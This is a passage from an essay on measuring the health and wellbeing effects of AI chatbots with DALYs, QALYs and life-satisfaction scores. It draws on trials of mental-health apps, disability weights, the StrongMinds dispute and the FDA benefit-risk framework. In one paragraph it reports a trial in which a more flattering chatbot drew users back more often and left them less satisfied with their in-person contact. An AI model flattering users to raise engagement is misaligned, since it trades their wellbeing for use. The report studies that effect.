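For DALYs, the weights in the Global Burden of Disease study are 0.396 for moderate depression and 0.145 for mild depression, according to *Cutaneous leishmaniasis and co-morbid major depressive disorder*, which borrows them for a study of a skin disease. The chatbot averts

$$(0.396 - 0.145) \times 0.5 \approx 0.13 \text{ DALYs}$$

These gains are worth about 37 and 46 days of full health, which is close agreement for two scales built from different questions. Depression often eases on its own, and if half of the improvement would have happened without the chatbot, both gains are half as large.

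The answer depends on the weights. *Estimation of Years Lived with Disability Using a Prevalence-Based Approach* uses weights from a Korean survey that are much higher at every level of severity.

| Weights | Mild | Moderate | Severe | DALYs averted if moderate depression becomes mild for six months | DALYs averted if it disappears for six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease | 0.145 | 0.396 | 0.658 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
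| Korean survey | 0.551 | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

With the Korean weights, partial relief is worth slightly less and full recovery is worth nearly twice as much. The value of easing an illness depends on the difference between the weights for a person's states before and after, so a high weight for the illness does not guarantee a high value for easing it.

### Trials of digital therapy

The most relevant trial so far is of Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI conversational agent with guided exercises and a mood diary. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, gave free access to half of 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. Over six months, 50% of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the others. The researchers multiplied this 12-point difference by half a year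 and by the weight for moderate depression:

$$0.12 \times 0.5 \times 0.396 \approx 0.0238 \text{ DALYs averted per woman}$$

That is about nine days of full health for each woman offered the app, including those who never opened it.

The researchers acknowledge that the calculation is rough. Using the full weight of 0.396 assumes that every woman who moved below the threshold recovered completely. If they moved to mild depression instead, the figure falls to 0.015. With the Korean weights, it would be 0.045 for full recovery and 0.012 for a move to mild depression. Estimates from the same trial data can therefore differ almost fourfold, even without accounting for uncertainty about the trial itself.

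Other errors make the total too low. It leaves out anxiety, which also eased, any benefit beyond six months, and improvement that didn't cross the threshold. The women's depression questionnaire was scored from 0 to 24, with 10 or more counting as at least moderate. A woman who went from 10 to 9 therefore adds to the total, while one who went from 23 to 10 adds nothing.

Other methods convert symptoms into health weights more finely. *Internet-Based Mental Health Intervention for Depressive Symptoms in Young Adults*, which models online therapy for students in Hong Kong, gives each level of severity its own weight, taken from earlier analyses, and adds up the time that hypothetical students spend at each level. A statistical conversion can avoid levels altogether. *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* explains that researchers for the 2010 Global Burden of Disease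 study asked volunteers to fill in a general health questionnaire as though they were in each of 62 described states, then used the answers to link questionnaire scores to weights.

Researchers can also skip the conversion by giving patients a health questionnaire directly. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with 244 adults in Shenzhen in *Cost Utility Analysis of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Major Depressive Disorder*. Half took an eight-week online therapy course, without AI or a therapist, and half waited. After adjustment for differences at the start, the course group gained 0.0046 more QALYs than the waiting group, which is less than two days of full health and was not statistically significant. The researchers also estimated a gain of 0.0278 QALYs over 12 months, but the waiting group started the course after eight weeks, so the researchers had to predict how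 its members would have fared without it.

A third trial, reported in *Economic evaluation of digitally supported therapy for people with psychosis* (McCrone, Gkaintatzi and colleagues, 2025), tested a more demanding treatment with 345 people who heard distressing voices. A therapist and patient create a digital face for the voice, and the therapist speaks through it while the patient learns to answer back. Patients completed EQ-5D at the start and after 16 and 28 weeks. Compared with usual care, those offered a short course gained 0.0159 QALYs and those offered a longer one gained 0.0173, but both ranges of uncertainty include zero. The therapy reduced patients' distress about the voices by week 16, but that effect was gone by week 28.

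| Trial | Treatment | Gain per person | In days of full health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelucci and colleagues | App with an AI conversational agent | 0.0238 DALYs averted | about 9 |
| McCrone and colleagues | Therapist speaking through a digital face (longer course) | 0.0173 QALYs | about 6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Online course without AI or a therapist | 0.0046 QALYs | under 2 |

This table does not show that AI therapy works best, because the trials enrolled different patients for different lengths of time and the largest figure comes from the most generous conversion. Short trials also cannot produce large gains. The patients in Shenzhen started with an average health weight of about 0.54, so even an instant cure lasting three months would have gained them only about 0.11 QALYs each.

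Small gains of this kind are still far easier to detect than changes in the number of deaths. Zhou and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a change in symptoms, and it was too small for QALYs. Judging from their margin of error, a trial of about 700 similar people would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.0046 QALYs. Detecting a 10% fall in suicides would take about 17 million people in each group. The comparison is a little unfair because everyone in the Shenzhen trial had depression and most chatbot users do not, but the gap is very large.

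### Public weights and patients' lives

Most of the people who set the weights have never been in the health states they judge. *A Patient’s Perspective of Measuring Health Outcomes* is an essay by someone who spent about a year bedbound, slept 22 hours a day and struggled to breathe. Many healthy people told the author, "If it were me, I’d rather die", but the author never wished for death, even at the worst point.

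Adaptation explains part of the gap. People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect, because they have found new ways of doing things and think about the condition less. People asked to imagine the disability during an interview focus almost entirely on it.

When patients rate life with their disability higher than the public does, using their weights gives more credit for keeping them alive and less for curing them. Suppose the public gives a disability a weight of 0.5 and the people who have it give it 0.8. With the public's weight, an extra year of life with the disability is worth 0.5 QALYs, and so is curing it for a year. With the patients' weight, the extra year is worth 0.8 QALYs and the cure only 0.2. The two values always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. The usual argument for public weights is that the public pays for the health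 service and might one day need any of its treatments. That argument is weaker for a private company's chatbot, whose users bear the results themselves.

Patients don't always rate their condition more mildly than the public does. In *Patients’ Self-Reported Disability Weights of Top-Ranking Diseases in Thailand*, people with depression gave their own condition average weights between 0.316 and 0.539 on the DALY scale, depending on the method. The Global Burden of Disease weight for moderate depression, 0.396, is within that range. Under the time trade-off method, patients with severe depression did not give significantly worse weights than those with mild depression, so asking patients has its own measurement problems.

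A more basic problem is that a time trade-off concerns one's own life, whereas someone who decides whether to release a model is distributing gains and losses among other people. The essay gives the example of a person who would rather die than be confined to bed, but who would be appalled if a health service used that answer to refuse life-extending treatment to bedridden people. The Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, has noticed the same tension. Its *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* reports that many people who consider end-of-life care from society's point of view would put improving patients' lives ahead of prolonging them. The new UK weights, which come from questions about people's own health, tend to favour treatments that prolong life.

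Surveyors can ask about social value directly with a person trade-off, in which respondents compare helping one group of people with helping another. If curing 500 people of a condition for a year seems as valuable as giving 100 healthy people an extra year of life, the condition has a weight of 1 − 100/500, or 0.8. Few of the weights in use come from this method, but it is probably closer to the decision whether to release an AI system.

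### Credit for extending disabled people's lives

Ten extra years of life count as 5 QALYs for a person with a health weight of 0.5, 7 for a person with a weight of 0.7, and 10 for a person in full health. A QALY total therefore treats the lives of disabled and chronically ill people as less worth saving. The woman in Seattle whose family blames ChatGPT's advice for her fatal seizure had seizures almost daily, so a QALY total would count her death as a smaller loss than the death of a healthy woman of 31.

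According to the essay, the effect can also reinforce itself. Disabled people face more obstacles to care, from inaccessible clinics to doctors who dismiss their symptoms. Some therefore die earlier, and a shorter life expectancy reduces the QALYs that any treatment can give them.

A commenter on the essay, who also writes from personal experience of disability, accepts much of this but points out that a limited budget forces hard choices whatever the unit. Health-adjusted totals count benefits to disabled people for less only when the benefit is a longer life, and they can also favour disabled people. The Global Burden of Disease weight for chronic fatigue after a viral infection is 0.22, so relieving five people of it for a year averts 1.1 DALYs, more than giving somebody else an extra year of healthy life would.

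US lawmakers and regulators have acted on the objection. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using a dollars-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 forbids Medicare, when negotiating drug prices, from using research in a way that values extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life less than extending another's. A 2024 US health department rule barred organisations that receive its funding from denying or limiting care on the basis of measures that discount life extension because of disability. These rules don't prevent a software company from calculating QALYs for its own product, but a hospital that used the result to decide which patients could have an AI service would face greater legal risk.

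The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US non-profit that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, publishes an alternative measure, the equal value life year, alongside the QALY. It gives every year of life that a treatment adds the same weight, about 0.85, which is the average for the US population. Ten extra years therefore count as 8.5 whether the patient's own health weight is 0.5 or 0.7. Health improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs. The drawback is that a treatment gets no extra credit for making the added years healthier.

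NICE instead multiplies the QALYs from some treatments for severe illness by 1.2 or 1.7. This favours people who stand to lose the most health, but it doesn't value everyone's survival equally. For AI systems the equal value life year looks like the better remedy, since a chatbot's most serious harms and benefits are deaths it causes or prevents. DALYs are another solution, because they count a death as the loss of the full remaining life expectancy whatever the person's health, provided that the analyst doesn't subtract the years of disability the person would have lived with.

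### States worse than death

Some people say in a time trade-off that they would rather die at once than live for ten years in the state described. The interviewer then changes the offer to some years in that state followed by full health, ten years in all, and varies the mixture until it seems exactly as good as immediate death. If eight bad years followed by two good ones are no better than dying, the state's weight solves 8*w* + 2 = 0, so it is −0.25. With *x* healthy years,

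$$w = -\frac{x}{10 - x}$$

This formula has no natural lower limit. The shortest period in the survey behind the 1990s UK weights was three months, and if a respondent said that 9.75 healthy years could not make up for three months in the state, the formula gave a weight of −39. In an average, that one answer would cancel out 39 answers rating the state as good as full health. The researchers therefore divided by 10 instead of 10 − *x*, which kept every weight above −1. They did this for statistical reasons, but it also limits how much the worst suffering can count.

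Methods like these largely determine how many health states fall below zero. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that more than a third did in the 1990s weights, compared with 5.1% in a 2018 set for England that combined time trade-offs with another kind of question. *EQ-5D population norms for England* gives the lowest weight as −0.594 in the 1990s set, −0.285 in the 2018 set and −0.567 in the set that NICE now recommends.

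Negative weights can make an early death count as a gain. If someone would have lived ten more years at a weight of −0.2, dying now raises their total for those years from −2 to 0, a gain of 2 QALYs. This is a serious problem when evaluating a system that talks to people in despair, because a careless tally could record a suicide as a benefit.

Part of the answer is to weigh the life the person would have gone on to have, instead of the worst month, because a crisis is usually much shorter than a life. Someone whose health weight would be −0.1 for two months and 0.8 for the following 40 years loses about 32 QALYs by dying at the start.

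That reply does not cover people whose state is permanent. The essay proposes making death the lowest point on the scale, which DALYs already do. But with a floor at zero, easing the worst suffering, such as by raising someone from −0.5 to 0, would count for nothing. An assessor could apply the floor only to the value of staying alive and keep negative weights for the relief of suffering. This is not strictly consistent, because saving someone at −0.2 would count as 0 and then raising them to 0.1 would add 0.3, although a year at 0.1 is worth only 0.1. That would be a small problem compared with counting a death as a benefit.

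### Mental health and loneliness

Only one of the five EQ-5D questions concerns mental health, and it asks about anxiety and depression together. McDonald, Mullett and Tsuchiya (2020) varied the wording of the EQ-5D's combined questions in two online surveys of 1,007 and 1,415 people. Their results suggest that people mostly answer the mental health question according to whichever condition is worse. If so, someone with severe depression and moderate anxiety would give the same answer after a chatbot had relieved the anxiety completely, and the gain in QALYs would be zero.

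Other health questionnaires cover more of mental life. Zhou and colleagues used one with separate questions on mental health, vitality and social functioning, which they consider more sensitive to changes in mental health. They note that in earlier studies of online therapy, switching between that questionnaire and EQ-5D reversed the conclusion about whether the therapy was worth its cost.

The new UK weights are a partial improvement. Anxiety and depression now count for more relative to other problems, but, as OHE points out, the weights for mild and moderate states are also closer together, so moving between two of them yields a smaller QALY gain. *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 past decisions with the new weights. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that for medicines outside cancer that improve life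 without lengthening it, the cost per QALY rose by a median of 59%. Since the costs were unchanged, the same health improvements now yield over a third fewer QALYs. None of those medicines treated a mental illness, and the two changes to the weights have opposite effects for depression, so it is unclear whether a therapy app would be credited with more QALYs or fewer.

Researchers can add extra questions to EQ-5D, and have done so for sleep and vision. Each addition makes the results harder to compare with those for other treatments, and that comparison was the main reason for using a common questionnaire. Loneliness is not among the five standard questions. The women with access to Mindsurf reported less loneliness, about ten more minutes of sleep a night and a stronger sense of control over their lives than the other women. These benefits counted toward the estimate of 0.0238 DALYs only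 so far as they helped bring a woman's depression below the threshold.

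## The case for asking people how their lives are going

Angelucci and colleagues report that women with access to Mindsurf missed slightly less work than those without it, exercised a little more often and were more likely to have a job. Their DALY estimate, however, counts only the change in depression. Much of what people do with chatbots has similar everyday effects. Help with a cover letter or a family quarrel rarely prevents a death or cures an illness, but if it matters, the people who get it should notice a difference in how their lives are going.

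A survey can ask people to rate their lives as a whole. Each person then decides how much work, money, friends and health matter, so no outside panel has to set the weights. Nobody has to list the possible effects in advance either. Someone who loses years of photos to a wrongful account ban may give a lower rating even if nobody thought to list such bans. Double counting is also less of a problem, because a person who becomes dependent on a chatbot and then has a breakdown gives a single rating that covers both.

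The answers also come from people's own experience, whereas most QALY weights come from people imagining an illness. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, argues that using these answers can change funding priorities, because they give mental health more weight than DALYs or measures of income do.

People can report how their lives are going more accurately than they can explain why. The survey should therefore ask about their lives without mentioning the chatbot, and researchers should use a comparison group to estimate the chatbot's effect.

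### Questions about a life, a day and a moment

The standard question is "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?", and answers run from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". The Gallup polls instead ask people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom. Researchers often use the two questions interchangeably, though they may capture slightly different things, according to *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a briefing from The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. Single answers are noisy. When people answer again soon afterwards, their two answers correlate at about 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averages over thousands of people are much steadier.

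Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile the things they do are, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. A standard WELLBY uses only the life satisfaction rating. One rating can change without the others. For example, someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might feel happier from day to day without becoming more satisfied with their life.

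In mood sampling, researchers ask people a simpler question many times. In the Mindsurf trial, women received a weekly WhatsApp message and replied with a happy, neutral or sad emoji. This method picks up short-lived changes that a survey every few months would miss, but it depends on people continuing to reply. The response rate fell from 87% in the first week to 75% in the last, and women with access to the app were 9 percentage points more likely to miss a message. The researchers therefore also calculated how far the missing replies could have shifted the result.

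Loneliness scales cover one part of life in more detail, averaging the answers to several questions about feeling isolated or left out. Loneliness is different from being alone, so careful researchers also ask how much time people spend with others.

According to a briefing on children's wellbeing from the CEP, an economics research centre at the London School of Economics, life-satisfaction questions are suitable for children over 10, while measures of happiness or behaviour may suit younger ones better.

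### From answers to WELLBYs

Since a WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, the total for a whole population is

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sum_t \delta^t \left( S_{it} - S^0_{it} \right)$$

where *S* is person *i*'s score in year *t* with the AI system and *S⁰* is the score that person would have given without it. The discount factor, δ, is 1 if future years count as much as the present one and slightly less than 1 if they count for less.

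Take the person with moderate depression who started talking to a chatbot, which was worth 0.1 QALYs over six months. Suppose that life satisfaction rose from 4 to 5.5 during that time and would otherwise have stayed at 4. The gain is

$$(5.5 - 4) \times 0.5 = 0.75 \text{ WELLBYs}$$

If the person would have recovered to 4.5 without the chatbot, the gain is 0.5. If satisfaction rose to 5.5 at once and then fell steadily back to 4, the gain is 0.375. A gain of 0.75 could also come from 30 people who each gained a tenth of a point for three months.

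The WELLBY figure looks larger than the QALY figure only because the units differ. A year in full health is one QALY, while a year at a life satisfaction of 8 is several WELLBYs. Comparing the two requires an exchange rate, usually in money, and the CEP's briefing values an adult WELLBY at £15,920. Valuing deaths also requires assuming a neutral point, which cancels out when an AI system changes how people live but not how many survive.

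### What trials of AI use have measured

The largest test of everyday advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 UK adults a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions.

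Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined wellbeing score (uncertainty range 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, and the true difference could easily be zero. The score combined the four official questions with nine other measures of symptoms, sleep, work and mood. The trial therefore collected answers about life satisfaction but reported no separate effect on it.

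The same trial shows why asking people about the chatbot is a poor substitute for asking how their lives are going. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The gap was just as large in the group that chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, between 6% and 8% of participants in every group, including the hobby group, had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety. Without a comparison group, those cases could have looked like harm from AI advice.

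The trial compared two kinds of conversation, so it can't show whether talking to the model was better than not using it. A filter also removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. It affected only 0.09% of messages, but it made the tested system slightly safer than the public product.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a longer trial for MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use, but not life satisfaction.

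Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. The study had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Differences between the assigned groups were small. On the loneliness scale, which runs from 1 to 4, people with the neutral voice ended 0.04 lower than those who typed. People given personal topics ended 0.03 higher than those who chose their own, but they were less dependent on the chatbot. Without a common unit such as life satisfaction, it's unclear whether personal conversations left people better or worse off.

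These comparisons also hold time spent with the chatbot constant. This complicates them because the expressive voice itself led people to use the chatbot for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so people who typed for six minutes a day may differ in other ways from those who spoke for six.

*Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, by Schöne, Salecha and colleagues, reports a trial that measured life satisfaction. The trial assigned 2,922 people to a control chatbot or to one of four chatbots that each led them through an exercise from psychological research: recalling a good experience in detail, expressing gratitude to someone they knew, reflecting on what gave their life meaning, or retelling their life as a hero's journey. All four improved life satisfaction, mood and meaning in life compared with the control, and eased anxiety and low mood.

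The gains were short-term, and the researchers warn that the results do not carry over to all emotional support from AI. Duration matters because a half-point rise is worth 0.0014 WELLBYs if it lasts a day and 0.5 if it lasts a year. A short exercise is also unlikely to change someone's life as a whole, so the better score may partly reflect a good mood at the moment of answering.

The Mindsurf trial had the longest follow-up and a control group that got the app only after six months. Women with access did better by 0.29 standard deviations on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing. A standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from the average. The part of the index closest to life satisfaction was the WHO-5, a questionnaire on recent mood and energy, which improved by 0.32 standard deviations after one month and 0.24 after six. Women with access were also 10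 percentage points more likely to send a happy emoji in the first week, and about 20 points more likely in weeks four to six. The trial did not include the standard life-satisfaction question.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Longest follow-up | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | Chat about hobbies with the same model | 2 to 3 weeks | Measured, but reported only within a combined score |
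| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | No group without a chatbot | 4 weeks | Not measured |
| Schöne and colleagues | 2,922 people | Control chatbot | Short-term | Measured and improved |
| Angelucci and colleagues | 1,964 Mexican women in distress | No access for six months | 6 months | Not measured, but mood and symptoms improved |

Estimating WELLBYs from any of these trials requires guessing either how long a gain lasted or how much a change in symptoms would change life satisfaction.

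How much people use a product is a poor measure of how much it helps them. In the Mindsurf trial, 82% of the women with access used the app in the first week and about 10% in the last, yet most of the benefit remained. When the researchers gave some women access for six months instead of three, use rose by 39% but mental health did not improve further. High use can also accompany harm. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people assigned to a more flattering chatbot were more likely to return to it and became less satisfied with their in-person contact with other people.

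### What surveys of users can add

Trials rarely last a year and seldom include people with long-standing attachments to a chatbot, so we also need observational studies. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured wellbeing with a questionnaire covering several aspects of psychological and social life. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to stay engaged, and those more engaged at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after adjusting for their wellbeing a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between engagement and lower wellbeing.

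The associations are small. The path from early engagement through later engagement to wellbeing amounts to 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations, and early engagement had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. More importantly, the researchers measured later engagement, time with others and wellbeing in the same survey. Someone who lost a close friend between the surveys might have become unhappy, seen fewer people and turned to a chatbot for company. Their answers would look the same as if chatbot use had ended the friendship. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey.

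*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) shows how much surveying people only once can mislead. It followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At any one time, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice tended to be lonelier and to have lower wellbeing, but this pattern did not hold for changes over time. Using it for programming was not linked to loneliness but was associated with falling wellbeing, though the study could not determine whether ChatGPT or the programming was responsible.

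The best-known finding of the trial by MIT and OpenAI has the same weakness. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, but they chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but people whose lives were getting worse during the four weeks may have talked more for that reason.

### Does a 7 mean the same to everyone?

People use the scale differently. Some almost never give a 9 or a 10, however good life is. The Unjournal sets out a simple model in which a person's true wellbeing *u* depends on the reported score *S*:

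$$u = a + b \times S$$

If two people differ only in *a*, one answers higher than the other at the same level of wellbeing, but a gain of one point means the same for both. If they differ in *b*, the same gain can mean different things, so a rise of two points is one unit of wellbeing for someone with a *b* of 0.5 and three units for someone with a *b* of 1.5.

Random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of cautious and expansive scorers, so a trial in one country can usually show whether a chatbot helped. Differences in scoring habits become a problem again when someone adds up gains across countries, which is necessary to calculate a total for a product used worldwide.

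Benjamin and co-authors (2023) propose correcting for these habits with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everybody. For example, researchers could describe two strangers' lives and ask respondents to rate both. If one respondent gives them a 3 and a 7 and another gives them a 4 and a 6, a one-point change in the second respondent's rating of their own life probably means about twice as much as a one-point change in the first's. The correction makes the survey longer, and it relies on people rating strangers' lives by the same standards as their own.

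Bond and Lang (2019) raised the deeper problem that a survey shows a 7 is better than a 6, but not that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Suppose one chatbot raises contented users from 8 to 9 and another raises unhappy users from 2 to 4. If the steps are equal, as is usually assumed, the second does twice as much good. But if true wellbeing is the square of the score, which the survey answers also fit, the first chatbot's users gain 81 − 64 = 17 and the second's gain 16 − 4 = 12, so the ranking reverses.

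Kaiser and Lepinteur (2023), as The Unjournal summarises them, accept the mathematics but argue that the uneven spacing needed to overturn most findings is implausible. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) found, in data covering about 700,000 people, that those with lower scores were more likely to later leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, and that the relationship was close to a straight line. This is some evidence that people treat the steps between scores as roughly equal, although it concerns what they do, not how much better off they are.

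The spacing between steps also matters less when scores shift in the same direction across the whole scale. If a chatbot leaves fewer people below every point, changing the spacing cannot turn the gain into a loss. The Mindsurf results look like this, since access improved scores for depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing across the whole range. Bond and Lang's argument is stricter, because people who give the same answer can still differ in how well they are doing. Even so, a broad improvement is much harder to explain away than a small change in an average. Equal steps matter most when a company has to choose between a product that helps contented people and one that helps miserable people.

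### Adaptation, and answers that please

A score can also return to its old level after a real improvement. Suppose an AI system describes the surroundings to blind users, and their satisfaction rises by a point in the first month but is back where it started a year later. They may have got used to the help and feel no better than before, or their standards may have risen, so that a 6 now describes a better life than it used to. The WELLBY count is the same in both cases, but in the second it leaves out most of the benefit.

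Researchers sometimes ask people to rate their earlier life again by today's standards, which can reveal a change of standards, though memory is unreliable. Changing standards are a bigger problem when evaluating chatbots that set out to change how people see their lives. Someone who has just retold their life as a hero's journey may be better off, or may have changed what they count as a 7, or both.

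A life satisfaction score may miss some things people value. According to The Unjournal, work by Benjamin and co-authors found that people often choose options they expect to leave them less satisfied, for the sake of something else they care about. For example, a student might choose a harder degree and use an AI tutor to get through it, while expecting to be less satisfied.

People may also report feeling better because they think the researcher hopes for it. Angelucci and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The app's effects were no larger among women who tended to give socially acceptable answers at the start, and women with access did not value taking part in the study more than the others did. Telling a random subset of participants what the researchers expected to find did not increase the estimated effect. The evidence from outcomes that are hard to fake is weaker. Sleep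 improved, but the researchers calculated its length from bedtimes and waking times that the women reported. In the timed tests of attention and effort, the app had no significant effect over the whole six months.

GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, doubts that telling people the hypothesis settles the question of bias. It argues that people in group therapy have already spent weeks forming a view of what the programme is supposed to do for them, so a sentence from a surveyor may not change it. GiveWell therefore reduces the measured effect of therapy by 20%, a figure it calls speculative. The bias may be smaller for AI products because users have no therapist to disappoint, but those who like a chatbot could still want to speak well of it.

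### How symptom scores become WELLBYs

Most studies of mental health treatments record symptoms rather than life satisfaction, so the Happier Lives Institute often uses symptom scores as a proxy (Dupret, McGuire and colleagues, 2024, *Converting measures of mental health and wellbeing into WELLBYs*). A long dispute over one charity shows how much the results depend on the conversion from symptoms to life satisfaction and on related assumptions.

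StrongMinds runs group therapy for women with depression, mainly in Uganda and Zambia. To estimate its benefits, the Happier Lives Institute first multiplied the fall in depression, measured in standard deviations (SDs), by how long the improvement lasted, which gives SD-years. It then added the benefit to other members of the household. Finally, it assumed that an improvement of one SD in depression equals one SD in life satisfaction, and that one SD in life satisfaction is 2.17 points. In March 2023, GiveWell repeated the calculation with its own assumptions.

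| Step | Happier Lives Institute | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the woman treated, in SD-years | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| Multiplier for the rest of the household | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Life-satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| WELLBYs per woman treated | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Cost per woman treated | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

GiveWell used a lower conversion rate for two reasons. In five studies that measured both outcomes, therapy improved subjective wellbeing by 0.89 standard deviations for each standard deviation of improvement in depression, so GiveWell took off 10%. It took off another 20% because women chosen for being depressed probably differ less from one another in life satisfaction than the general population does, so one standard deviation covers fewer points. There is also a conceptual doubt about the conversion, because someone with no symptoms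 of depression may not be completely satisfied with life.

Changing only the conversion rate lowers the institute's result from 77 to about 56 WELLBYs per $1,000. GiveWell's most pessimistic rate, 1.22 points, would lower it to about 43. The rest of the gap comes mostly from the household multiplier and from discounts for answers meant to please, unpublished studies and weaker results at larger scale. The conversion rate accounts for the smallest part of the gap, but only that part would disappear if the studies had asked about life satisfaction.

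McGuire, a researcher at the Happier Lives Institute, replied with a revised estimate of 10.5 WELLBYs per treatment, or 62 per $1,000. The institute accepted that a discount of up to 15% for the conversion was plausible. A November 2024 update to its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) lowered the estimate to 40 per $1,000, about half of the original. The update used new methods and data, including a trial of StrongMinds by Baird and colleagues that found small, statistically insignificant effects.

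Two anonymous reviewers for The Unjournal praised the 2024 analysis, but one warned that "a different set of perfectly justifiable choices" might change which charity came out ahead. In its reply, the Happier Lives Institute (2025) argued that anyone who has to recommend a charity must make judgment calls, and that the honest thing to do is publish the results of the alternatives. One such call was how much weight to give the Baird trial. The institute gave it about 20% because it tested StrongMinds itself, although the institute considers the trial a poor guide to how the charity works today. The trial would have had about 3% if it had been treated as one of the 84 studies in the wider analysis. Relying only on the wider analysis would have raised the estimate from 40 to 51 WELLBYs per $1,000.

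Converting the Mindsurf trial's results to WELLBYs involves the same choices. An improvement of 0.29 standard deviations over half a year is 0.145 SD-years. At 2.17 points per standard deviation, that is 0.31 WELLBYs for each woman offered the app, and at 1.56 points it is 0.23. GiveWell's discount for answers given to please researchers would lower the second figure to 0.18. The women joined the trial because they were in distress, so the lower conversion rate is probably more accurate. The researchers already messaged the women every week, and asking about life satisfaction in a few of those messages would have made the conversion unnecessary.

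## The case against any single total

Some critics object to multiplying at all, whatever the unit, whereas the dispute over StrongMinds was about which numbers to multiply. These critics have two different reasons. On the side-by-side view, an AI system's effects are too unlike one another to share a unit, so an assessor should report each one separately and leave the weighing to judgment. On the no-offsetting view, benefits to some people cannot make up for certain harms to others, even if a perfect unit existed.

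One can hold either view without the other. US drug regulators report effects side by side but let benefits to many patients outweigh the deaths of a few. A company could calculate QALYs for everything it makes and still refuse to release anything that crosses a fixed limit, as some AI laboratories do with dangerous capabilities.

### Effects reported side by side

The best-developed version of the side-by-side view comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Since 2012 Congress has required the agency to use a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, which FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes. Reviewers fill in a table and then write a summary that weighs the benefits and risks in words. The framework is qualitative, so they don't have to convert the entries into a common unit.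 Here is how the invented health chatbot that reassured 10 million people and led 2,000 others to see a doctor late might look in the same layout.

| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Worry about symptoms, which is common and usually passes | Not serious for most users, so only a small risk is acceptable |
| Current options | Pharmacists, advice lines and web searches, though it is unclear how many users would have tried them | Most users have somewhere else to turn |
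| Benefit | Life satisfaction 0.1 points higher for three months among 10 million people | Small, short and widespread |
| Risk and risk management | Health weight 0.2 lower for two years among 2,000 people, some of whom might have responded to a clearer prompt to see a doctor | Serious for a few people and partly avoidable |

A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the company should improve the prompt before anyone else gets the chatbot, but would not have reached that conclusion from either total alone (−800 QALYs or +248,000 WELLBYs).

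The FDA's reviewers also consider things that a total leaves out. They ask whether patients can tell early that a drug isn't helping and stop taking it, and whether the people most likely to suffer serious side effects are also the most likely to benefit. For drugs that people misuse, they also consider the risks to those who never had a prescription.

The framework's weakness is that two reviewers could agree on every entry and still reach opposite decisions, and it would be hard to show that either had made a mistake. Duke-Margolis (2020), a health policy centre at Duke University, reported that many people involved in drug regulation were interested in more quantitative methods.

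For AI, the most explicit proposal is by Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*. They define a system's usefulness as the change in what a person can do because of it, and they keep this as a list of separate indicators:

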